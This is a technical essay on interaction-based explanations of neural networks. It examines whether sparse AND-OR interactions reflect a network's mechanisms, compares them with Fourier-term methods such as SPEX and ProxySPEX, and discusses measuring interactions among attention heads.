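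Suppose a network gives each of five words one point, adds up the points of the visible words and outputs the square of the total. The AND formula describes these outputs exactly with 15 interactions: an effect of 1 for each word and an effect of 2 for each of the ten pairs. But no step in the calculation checks whether a particular pair of words is present. A second network could produce the same outputs using a separate unit for each word and each pair. On the mechanistic reading, the 15 interactions would be true only of the second network.

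The difference matters to anyone who wants to change a network. If each effect had its own unit, one could switch off the interaction between two words and leave the other 14 effects alone. The squaring network has no such unit, and giving a word fewer points changes its own effect and the effects of all four pairs it belongs to.

### Patterns of the whole network

Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the network as a whole, and contrast their work with mechanistic interpretability, which studies what individual neurons and circuits do. They add that interactions transfer between inputs and between networks more than individual neurons do. They suggest that interactions may therefore be a "more fundamental aspect of neural network representations".

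They measured how well interactions transfer, but their main text and methods describe no comparable measurement for neurons. The comparison also favours interactions, because an interaction is a set of input variables, such as "seat, handle", and two networks that receive the same motorbike share those variables. Neurons have no common labels. Shuffling the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output, so there is no reason to expect the 17th neuron in one network to match the 17th in another. A fair comparison would first pair up neurons that respond to the same inputs.

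Agreement between networks also does not show that they compute their outputs in the same way. Two calculators give the same product even if one looks it up in a table and the other adds repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion section, where they concede that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of a network's inference patterns, and that a projection onto them is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They recommend the projection as a way to analyze the network. For language models, they compare interactions roughly to phrases the network has learned, which may differ from the phrases a person would pick out. In 2024, Ren and colleagues likewise wrote that it was "still hard to say" that interactions are the ultimate explanation of a network.

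The two aren't equivalent, partly because an AND-OR logical model covers only the masked versions of one input. It gives no output for the same sentence with one word replaced, or for the same motorbike with a slightly larger wheel. Even on the masked versions, a network can have a projection without having matching parts, as the squaring network does.

The concession is therefore close to the functional reading, but it is harder to reconcile with the main text, where Zhang and colleagues set out to explain why a network "only uses a small number of interactions for inference". They also expect similar symbolic patterns in other black-box systems, because their proof doesn't depend on a network's architecture. But the proof relies only on average outputs, so it can't show how any system produces its outputs.

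### What makes an interaction "symbolic"?

Ren and colleagues use "symbolic" almost interchangeably with "sparse". They ask only whether a fairly small set of patterns can account for the changes in a network's score, not what a concept is in human cognition. In their abstract, they offer "sparse primitive inference patterns" as a more precise term for symbolic concepts.

Each pattern has a discrete trigger, which is either on or off, and a numerical effect. The trigger is discrete because the experiment either masks a variable or leaves it visible. Even if a network's score fell smoothly as a patch of a photograph faded, the method would still describe that patch with an on-off trigger, because the experiment never includes a half-faded patch.

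In logic and computer science, a symbol can usually stand for different things. The rule "if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z" holds for any three people. An interaction between "take", "it" and "easy" concerns those words in one sentence, and its effect may differ in another sentence. Some interactions recur across faces or motorbikes, but only after people have matched the parts of one to the parts of another.

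Ren and colleagues argue that recurrence follows from sparsity and universal matching, because a network with different salient interactions for each input would have to encode a very large number of them. However, their theorem limits the number of interactions for one input, and none of its conditions limits the total across inputs, so recurrence needs separate evidence. For example, if 1,000 sentences had 50 interactions each and shared none, the total would be 50,000, but the interactions for each sentence would still be sparse.

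### Symbols inside language models

Other researchers use "symbolic" for rules that apply to arbitrary words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B, an openly available language model, continues a simple pattern. Given "cup tree cup, sand lamp sand, moon chair", it should continue with "moon". Each prompt followed either this ABA pattern or an ABB pattern, with words chosen at random so that associations between particular words couldn't help. The model answered correctly 95 per cent of the time.

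They identified three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, represent the last word of each example by its role: A if it repeats the first word, B if it repeats the second.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

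The evidence comes from changing the model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but had a different role, as in "cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup". They copied the activity of individual heads from one prompt to the other and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one the other rule would give. As they switched off the highest-scoring heads, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. They had to switch off almost all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

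The heads that represent the roles also retain some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably implements an approximate version of the three steps.

An AND-OR list could not express the ABA rule. Masking shows how the score changes when "cup" is missing, but not when another word replaces it. The list might include an interaction between the two occurrences of "cup", but this wouldn't show whether the effect depends on their being the same word. Comparing the lists for many prompts position by position would give indirect evidence. If the same positions interacted whatever the words were, the effect would be very unlikely to depend on particular words. Ren and colleagues describe distinguishing memorisation from logical reasoning as an open challenge for interactions.

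Correct answers don't show whether a network's processing is symbolic either. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a similar task. In one version of the training data, any word could have either role. In another, each word had only one role, so a model could learn each word's role. Models trained on either version were almost perfectly accurate on new prompts of the same type.

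Li and Webb then calculated the average internal activity for each rule at the last word of the example, subtracted one rule's average and added the other's. In models trained without fixed roles, 98 per cent of answers switched to those the other rule would give. In models trained with fixed roles, almost none did, so the two kinds of model worked differently internally despite their similar accuracy.

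Models can solve the same task in different ways. Li and Webb's transformers had symbol abstraction heads but lacked the other two kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B. The transformers applied the rule by gradually rotating their internal representation of the unfinished example. Networks without attention heads also passed the switching test, and Li and Webb don't know how these networks implement the rule. Interventions can thus show that an internal representation causes an answer without revealing the whole computation.

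### A simpler explanation for short lists

A network could have a short list of interactions simply because it responds smoothly to its inputs. A related property of functions with on-off inputs is sensitivity, the number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all combinations of input values. Parity, the odd-or-even task, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any input changes the answer.

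In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) draw on a mathematical result that low-sensitivity functions can be approximated by sums of functions that each depend on only a few inputs. A sum of a few low-order interactions has this form.

They also found that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, tend to compute such functions even before training. They gave LSTMs random parameters and converted the outputs on seven-digit binary strings into yes-or-no answers, using the cut-off that made the answers vary most so that they wouldn't be nearly constant. The resulting functions were consistently less sensitive than functions chosen at random. When they trained LSTMs on functions of known sensitivity, the networks learned low-sensitivity ones perfectly in fewer steps, but did little better than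 chance on high-sensitivity ones even after 100,000 steps.

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) report that transformers have an even stronger preference. They trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 binary strings with random labels until the networks made no errors. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both, but ended much lower in the transformers. It also rose during training on two collections of texts labelled by sentiment.

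This is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' claim that sparsity comes from the task rather than the architecture. Nothing in random labels favors a smooth response, yet two architectures that fitted the same labels differed in how smoothly they responded. Bhattamishra and colleagues didn't extract interactions, so their result doesn't refute the claim, and the task may well contribute too. Extracting interactions from both types of network after the same random-label training would test the claim directly.

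The sensitivity studies mostly changed binary digits in small networks, whereas the Shanghai group masks parts of a single sentence or photograph, so the preference for smooth functions may not carry over. If it does, it would explain why networks learn low-order interactions first, and that observation therefore doesn't favour the AND-OR account.

AND effects magnify small irregularities in a network's outputs, so the group's finding that interactions in untrained networks are mostly of medium order may not count against the simpler explanation. Suppose that each of ten words adds 0.1 to a score and that each output also has an independent irregularity of about 0.01. The sum of the words' separate effects explains 99.6 per cent of the variance in the outputs, yet before any noise correction the fifth-order effects have about 11 times the total strength of the first-order ones. A fit with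 only low-order terms would show how smooth an untrained network's outputs are.

### What would tell the two accounts apart?

A smooth function has a short description in several mathematical languages, but a genuine AND among many variables has a short description in only some of them. Besides AND and OR terms, one can use Fourier terms, which other researchers use to recover interactions from a limited number of masks. A Fourier term adds an amount when an even number of the variables in its set are masked and subtracts it when the number is odd. For five variables, leaving out constants, exact descriptions need these numbers of terms:

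| Score | AND terms | OR terms | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each visible variable | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Square of the number of visible variables | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 only if all are visible | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 1 if at least one is visible | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| 1 if an odd number are visible | 31 | 31 | 1 |

Researchers could therefore fit a network's outputs twice, once with a fixed number of AND-OR terms and once with the same number of Fourier terms. If both fits were equally good on held-out masked samples, smoothness would be enough to explain the short lists. If the AND-OR fit were much better, the outputs would have a structure that smoothness alone doesn't explain. Testing on held-out samples is important because the AND-OR method has about twice as many terms to choose from.

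The comparison should also report errors separately for each number of masked variables. An AND interaction among five words of a ten-word sentence takes effect in only one in 32 masked samples, so leaving it out may barely lower the overall R². But it always takes effect in the complete sentence, which is usually the input people want to explain.

Measuring sensitivity alone wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. An AND of five variables has an average sensitivity of about 0.3, compared with 5 for parity, because flipping one input usually leaves its output at 0. A network biased toward low-sensitivity functions could therefore learn AND and OR rules too. Even if the AND-OR fit were clearly better, that would support only the functional reading, because the result would only be about outputs.

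### Interactions layer by layer

Of the group's studies, the 2024 one by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to examining a network's internal computation. It follows interactions from one layer to the next. Features in different layers have no natural correspondence, so researchers can't compare them directly. Cheng and colleagues keep the network fixed and train a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer's features to do the network's own task. They then mask parts of the input and extract interactions from each probe's score. They can compare these interactions across layers because all of them refer to the same input variables.

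The interactions of each order can be divided into three amounts: overlap, forgotten and new. Suppose an interaction has an effect of 3 in a middle layer and 2 in the final output. The overlap is 2, the forgotten amount is 1 and the new amount is 0. If the effects have opposite signs, there is no overlap, so the middle layer's 3 counts as forgotten and the final output's 2 as new.

Cheng and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and to two versions of BERT trained on film reviews. In most networks, the early and middle layers contained most of the interactions in the final output, along with many that later disappeared. The share of interactions that would later disappear rose and then fell across the layers. They conclude that later layers mainly remove redundant interactions. High-order interactions were less stable, and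 even late layers encoded them at only part of their final strength.

A probe shows what a weighted sum can extract from a layer, which may differ from what the network's later layers use. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that the difference is central to their findings, because middle layers contain redundant patterns that the network later discards. However, they assume that the patterns belong to the network and not just to the probe. Each layer has its own probe and its own fitted list, so an interaction could vanish between layers because two probes weight similar features differently, or because the fitting procedure produced another of the many possible lists. Masking adds to the uncertainty, because they train the probes on ordinary training data and then apply them to masked inputs.

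Each layer's list is also a functional description of the lower part of the network plus a probe. In the squaring network, a probe on the layer that holds the total would show five first-order effects, and the ten pair effects would appear only after the squaring step. The method would correctly locate the step where the pairs begin to interact, even though nothing in the network detects a pair.

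An intervention like those of Yang and colleagues would test the mechanistic reading more directly. Researchers could remove the part of one layer's features that carries a particular interaction, run the remaining layers, and check whether only that interaction disappears from the final output. Cheng and colleagues report no such test in their main text. A network with a separate unit for each pair would pass this test, but the squaring network would fail because any change to the total would alter several effects at once.

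## Does sparsity make interactions affordable to measure in large models?

Researchers outside the Shanghai group have used sparsity to extract interactions from texts of several hundred words by running a model thousands or tens of thousands of times. The exact formulas would need more runs than any computer could perform. The results suggest that short lists of interactions can also describe a model's outputs on long inputs, but the evidence is mostly for lists of Fourier terms rather than AND and OR terms. There is much less evidence about interactions among a model's internal components, such as its attention heads.

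### What exact extraction costs

The number of model runs that the AND and OR formulas require doubles with each additional variable, from 1,024 for ten variables to about a million for twenty. Treating the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, as variables would require about 2 × 10^43 runs.

In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), switching off some of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and testing the model on 120 questions took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, exact extraction would take half an hour for ten heads and almost three weeks for twenty.

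Sparsity alone doesn't make interactions practical to measure in large models, because we can know that few effects are large without knowing which ones. A text of 100 words has about 79 million sets of up to five words, and calculating the AND effect of a single five-word set takes 32 runs of the model. A practical method has to find the large effects without checking each set separately.

### How a few masks can find the large effects

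*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to group testing. Doctors can find the few infected soldiers in an army by pooling blood samples from many soldiers and testing each pool. A negative result clears everyone in that pool.

The algorithm pools interactions by keeping some variables visible, so that their interactions with the other variables count toward the effects of those others. Suppose a text has ten words and only two interactions. Words 1 and 7 together add 3 to the score, and words 2, 5 and 9 together add 2. An experimenter runs the model on all eight ways of masking words 1 to 3 and leaves the other seven words visible. The AND formula then gives an effect of 3 for word 1 and 2 for word 2. Both amounts are correct, but the experimenter still doesn't know which other words belong to each interaction.

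To find them, the experimenter repeats the eight runs with word 4 masked. Both effects stay the same, so word 4 belongs to neither set. When word 5 is masked instead, the effect of 2 disappears, so word 5 belongs to that set. Testing words 4 to 10 this way identifies both interactions with 64 runs instead of 1,024.

Sometimes two interactions fall into the same pool. If the second one were among words 1, 5 and 9, word 1 would seem to have an effect of 5, and masking word 7 would reduce it to 2. Masking a word either leaves a single interaction's effect unchanged or removes it entirely, so a partial drop means the pool contains more than one. Repeating the procedure with a different choice of words, such as 5 to 7, separates them. Once the algorithm has identified an interaction, it also subtracts it from every other pool that contains it, which can leave another interaction alone in its pool.

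For K interactions among n variables, the number of model runs needed grows in proportion to K times n. If no interaction has more than t variables, masking variables in groups reduces this to K times t times the logarithm of n. These guarantees assume that the interacting sets are scattered at random and that n is large. In a simulation with 1,000 variables and 100 interactions, Kang and colleagues used on the order of 100,000 runs to recover every effect exactly.

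That simulation used functions that were sparse by design. For real models, they calculated all the AND effects for inputs with about 20 variables. A few thousand of the roughly one million effects were enough to bring R² close to 1 for a breast-cancer classifier built from decision trees and two BERT models, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions.

A few thousand terms is a small share of a million, but many more than the 100 AND and OR terms that gave Zhang and colleagues an R² of 0.997 for ten variables. The models, masks and types of term all differ, so the increase may not come only from the extra variables. A few thousand is also about as many terms as a complete list of low-order effects would contain, since 20 variables form 1,350 sets of up to three and 6,195 sets of up to four.

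Kang and colleagues also test additive models, in which each variable has one fixed effect. With equally long lists, interactions gave a much higher R² for the breast-cancer and sentiment models. They made less difference for the multiple-choice model, probably because a single sentence usually contained the whole answer.

### Replacing AND terms with Fourier terms

In 2025, some of the same researchers reported that their earlier algorithm fails in practice, because AND effects amplify small irregularities in the outputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore search for Fourier terms, which depend on whether an even or odd number of the variables in a set are masked. The Fourier coefficient of a set T is

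F(T) = 2^(−n) Σ_L (−1)^(|T∖L|) v(x_L)

where L runs over all possible sets of visible variables. Each coefficient is an average of outputs with plus and minus signs, so independent irregularities mostly cancel. With ten variables and irregularities of size 0.1, each Fourier coefficient has a typical error of only 0.003, compared with 3.2 for the AND effect of all ten variables.

However, using the Fourier basis doesn't make a high-order AND easier to detect. An AND effect of 1 among all ten variables corresponds to 1,024 Fourier coefficients of about 0.001 each, so the error is about three times as large as the signal in either basis. The interaction affects the output in only one of the 1,024 masked samples, and changing the basis adds no evidence about it. Fourier terms are more reliable for effects that appear in many masked samples, which are mostly low-order.

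SPEX chooses its masks so that a few on-off switches control all the words. Eight switches give 256 masked samples, and their Fourier transform gives 256 sums, each pooling a different group of coefficients. SPEX then repeats the runs with certain words flipped from masked to visible or from visible to masked. Flipping a group of words reverses the sign of a coefficient if the coefficient's set contains an odd number of those words. The pattern of reversals over several flips is a signature of the set.

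SPEX chooses which words to flip using an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so it can identify a set even if some of the signs are wrong. In the published experiments, the basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, it is guaranteed to identify a set of three words despite two wrong signs, but a set of five only if every sign is right. A refinement that tries several likely sign patterns can sometimes succeed beyond this limit.

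With these settings, 100 variables take about 25,000 runs and 1,000 variables take about 38,000. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but even 25,000 runs of a large model is a lot of computation for one explanation.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, questions about several Wikipedia articles and questions that require counting or arithmetic. For each input, they used 10,000 random masks to calculate R², a measure of how well the fitted terms predict a model's response to masking. For long inputs, SPEX's R² was up to 20 per cent higher than that of methods that give each word or sentence a single score.

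SPEX also found interactions in GPT-4o mini, a commercial model whose internal workings the researchers couldn't inspect. They gave the model a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", made the model less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the usual version of the problem.

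Another test compared the interactions with human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each Wikipedia question. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of the three annotated sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations only list sentences, whereas SPEX describes how parts of the input combine. The overlap therefore supports the choice of sentences but doesn't show whether the model combined them as the interaction describes.

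### Using one interaction to find another

ProxySPEX reduces the number of model runs by assuming that when an interaction among several variables is important, interactions among subsets of those variables usually are too. To test this, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its R² exceeded 0.9. They then removed one variable at a time from each of the strongest Fourier terms. On average, more than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest terms.

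ProxySPEX uses this pattern in three steps:

1. Run the model on random masks and record the outputs.
2. Train a series of small decision trees to predict those outputs from the masks.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the strongest ones.

Decision trees suit this problem because they split on one variable at a time, so they tend to find large interactions by building on smaller ones. But they performed poorly in simulations with unrelated five-variable Fourier terms and no smaller terms to build on.

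ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally good match. It was only about three times as fast for a sentiment model and five times as fast for an image-captioning one, because fitting the trees also takes time. On 1,000 new random masks, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than an additive model's.

### Do long inputs still have short lists?

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier terms were enough to match the performance of the full set of terms extracted from the trees. The film reviews had between 256 and 512 words, so each review had more words than terms. A 400-word review has 79,800 pairs of words, so a model with only low-order interactions could still need far more than 200 terms. This result is therefore better evidence of sparsity than the ten-variable experiments, where 55 terms cover every single variable and pair.

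The 200 terms match what the trees learned, though, which may not be everything the model does. Both lists omit any behaviour that the trees missed, so the R² on new masks matters more. A high R² is evidence for a short list even if the algorithm's assumptions are false. A low R² is harder to interpret, because the model may have too many interactions or the experimenter may have used too few masks.

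By contrast, the share of non-zero terms is almost meaningless at this scale. Kang and colleagues report that only about 10^(−100) per cent of possible Fourier coefficients were non-zero in their fitted models. But a text of 400 words has about 10^120 possible coefficients, so even a billion non-zero terms would be a smaller share.

Random masking also covers only a narrow range of inputs. If each of 400 words has an even chance of being masked, almost every masked sample has between 170 and 230 visible words. The complete review, with all 400 visible, is far outside this range. A list of interactions could therefore predict the model's outputs on these samples very well and still miss a long phrase that determines its output on the complete review.

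Butler and colleagues partly address this by starting from the complete input and masking the words or image patches that their method selects. Masking these changed the output over 20 per cent more than masking those chosen by an additive model. This suggests that the interactions are useful in practice outside the half-masked range, but it doesn't measure how well the list predicts the output there.

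A short Fourier list doesn't always give a short AND-OR list. A single Fourier term for five words corresponds to 31 AND effects and a constant. The sizes of these effects range from twice the Fourier coefficient, for single words, to 32 times the coefficient, for all five words together. 200 five-word terms with little overlap could therefore become more than 6,000 AND effects.

The family pattern makes this less likely. If a Fourier list contains every smaller set within each of its sets, converting it to AND terms can't introduce new sets, so 200 Fourier terms give at most 200 AND terms. The same is true of OR terms. An AND or OR interaction produces Fourier terms for all the smaller sets within its set, so we would expect these families if the Shanghai group's account were right. But they would also appear in the squaring network, where no component detects pairs of words, so they aren't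 evidence for that account over a simpler one based on smooth responses.

For inputs short enough that all low-order sets could be listed, Kang and colleagues found that fitting Fourier terms typically gave a higher R² than two established methods that fit AND terms. When every set up to a certain order is available, both types of term can express the same functions, so the difference must come from the fitting procedure. The comparison also left out OR terms. It doesn't refute the AND-OR account, but it gives no reason to prefer AND terms for prediction.

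### What sampled averages can certify

Checking several of the conditions in the Shanghai group's theory takes less computation than extracting interactions, because these conditions concern only the average output at each level of masking. An experimenter can estimate those averages from a limited number of random masks.

Zhang and colleagues merged the 25 blocks of their image networks into 13 variables because they could not run all 33 million masks. With at most 1,000 masks per level, they could have estimated the averages for all 25 blocks from about 21,000 runs.

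For longer inputs, it becomes hard to estimate the averages precisely enough. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 over 100 words, about 0.01 per word, and outputs at the same level of masking typically vary by 0.2. With 400 masks per level, each average has a typical error of 0.01, as large as the rise the experimenter is trying to confirm. Testing ten widely spaced levels, which takes about 4,000 runs, would be enough to show a general upward trend, but not that the average rises at every step.

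The total effect of each order is even harder to estimate. For an input of 100 words, the formula for the third-order total multiplies the average output with three words visible by the number of three-word sets, which is 161,700. An error of 0.01 in that average therefore becomes an error of about 1,600 in the total.

More masks would improve the averages but would never rule out cancellation, because the invented function with 262 equal interactions would pass the check with any number of masks. An experimenter who already has several thousand sampled outputs would learn more by fitting a short list of interactions to some of them and using that list to predict the rest. This test doesn't require a cancellation ratio.

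### From words to attention heads

All the formulas also work if the variables are attention heads, neurons or other model components instead of input words. A masked sample is then the same prompt run with some components switched off. The full set of effects still reproduces every output exactly, but experiments on input words can't show whether a few effects are enough when the variables are components.

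Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They studied 96 heads at a time, from three early, three middle or three late layers, and left the others on. For each group, they switched off 5,000 random combinations of heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions each time. They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep and tested the resulting models on the other 111 questions.

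The models chosen using interactions were more accurate than those chosen using an additive model for every group of layers and every number of heads tested. They also beat the best of 5,000 random selections. The heads' effects therefore aren't purely additive, and a few thousand runs are enough to find interactions that are useful on new questions. In later layers, interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in accuracy, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

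However, these interactions don't necessarily show how heads work together inside the model, because accuracy can show an interaction even when the heads' effects just add up. Suppose that the model answers a question correctly when a score is above zero, and that two heads each add 1 to the score, regardless of what the other does. If the score starts at −0.5, either head is enough, so accuracy shows an OR interaction. If it starts at −1.5, the model needs both heads, so accuracy shows an AND interaction.

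The method of switching heads off can also create interactions within a layer. Butler and colleagues set some heads' outputs to zero and scaled up the others in the layer to compensate, doubling them if half the heads were off. Suppose that a layer has two heads, which contribute 3 and 1. Together they give 4, but alone they give 6 and 2 after scaling. If the output is 0 with both off, the AND formula gives the pair an effect of 4 − 6 − 2 + 0 = −4, even though the original contributions simply add. This doesn't explain why interactions were stronger in later layers, because the researchers used the same scaling in every layer.

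The experiment also doesn't measure how many AND and OR terms are needed to describe the heads' effects. It relies on the assumption that a short Fourier description exists and shows that the result is useful for pruning. To test the Shanghai group's claim, researchers could use the log odds of an answer to a single prompt and measure how R² on new combinations of heads changes as they add AND and OR terms.

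### Would the sparsity conditions hold for components?

Both sparsity results assume that the average output rises as more variables become visible. A model can satisfy this assumption even if some of its components lower the score of the right answer. For example, if ten heads make fixed contributions, some of them negative, that add up to a positive number, the average output rises steadily as more heads are turned on.

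The condition can fail when one head suppresses the contributions of others. Suppose that nine heads each add 1 to the score and a tenth removes 80 per cent of what they add. The average score rises to 3 with six heads on, then falls to 1.8 with all ten, so neither sparsity result applies. Yet 18 AND effects describe the model exactly. Each of the nine heads has an effect of 1, and each pair of one of those heads with the suppressor has an effect of −0.8. A model can therefore fail the condition and still have few interactions.

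Backup heads, by contrast, create OR interactions. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score and another adds 2 only when the first is off. Switching off either head alone changes nothing, but switching off both lowers the score by 2, so the pair has an OR interaction of size 2. If the backup adds only 1.5, the pair has an OR interaction of size 1.5 and the main head has a separate effect of 0.5.

If any one of five heads can do the same job, a single OR term describes their joint effect, but a description using only AND terms needs 31. The 2024 theorem covers only AND interactions, so backup heads like these could make its bound uninformative even when the AND-OR description is short. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such a high-order OR as a single concept and removing it before counting the other interactions.

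Switching off many components at once may also damage a model more than masking the same share of words. If the model produces nothing useful with half its heads off, the average output stays near its minimum until most heads are on, then rises steeply. That would violate the power-law condition of 2024 unless its exponent were large, and could violate the smoothness condition of 2026. Butler and colleagues avoided this by leaving at least 928 of the 1,024 heads on. But their results describe only how the selected heads interact while the rest of the model is intact, just as results for a few words in a long prompt describe only how those words interact while the rest of the prompt is present.

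The replacement activity matters for components just as the baseline value does for words. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any constant part that later layers depend on. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to the prompt. These two choices define different functions of the on-off states, so the interactions can differ.

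Researchers can also copy a head's activity from another prompt. If they choose a new prompt at random for every run, the output varies for reasons unrelated to which heads are on. With random variation of 0.1 in each output, a fifth-order AND effect would have a typical error of almost 0.6. Using the same replacement prompt throughout one extraction avoids this variation. Repeating the extraction with other prompts and averaging the effects would make the result depend less on any one prompt, but the number of runs would grow in proportion to the number of prompts.

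### Measuring pairs of components directly

Researchers don't need to assume sparsity to measure interactions between pairs of heads. The OR formula starts with every variable visible, so for components it starts with the intact model. The first-order effect of a head is the drop in the score when only that head is off. The effect of a pair is the drop when both are off minus the sum of their separate drops. In the backup example, the separate drops are 0 and the joint drop is 2, so the pair has an effect of 2.

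GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Measuring all the first- and second-order effects of the all-OR description exactly would take 10,441 runs per prompt: one with the model intact, one with each head switched off alone, and one with each pair switched off. ProxySPEX would use about 8,300 runs at the highest sampling rate in its main experiments. It could also find some higher-order interactions, but would have to estimate them from heavily altered models. Measuring pairs directly keeps the model close to its normal state, which is an advantage if switching off half the heads would make it useless.

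This approach needs many more runs for larger sets or more components. Switching off every set of three heads in GPT-2 small would take another 487,344 runs. The model also has 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers, which form about 680 million pairs, so measuring even pairwise interactions between neurons would require some form of sparse recovery.

Butler and colleagues tried ProxySPEX on a problem of similar size, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 as the variables. They used 300,000 existing training runs, each with a random half of the images, to study how training images jointly affect a network's response to a test image. The method found pairs of near-duplicates whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and pairs that reinforced each other. ProxySPEX can therefore search for interactions among tens of thousands of variables, but these examples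 don't show what share of the important pairs it found.
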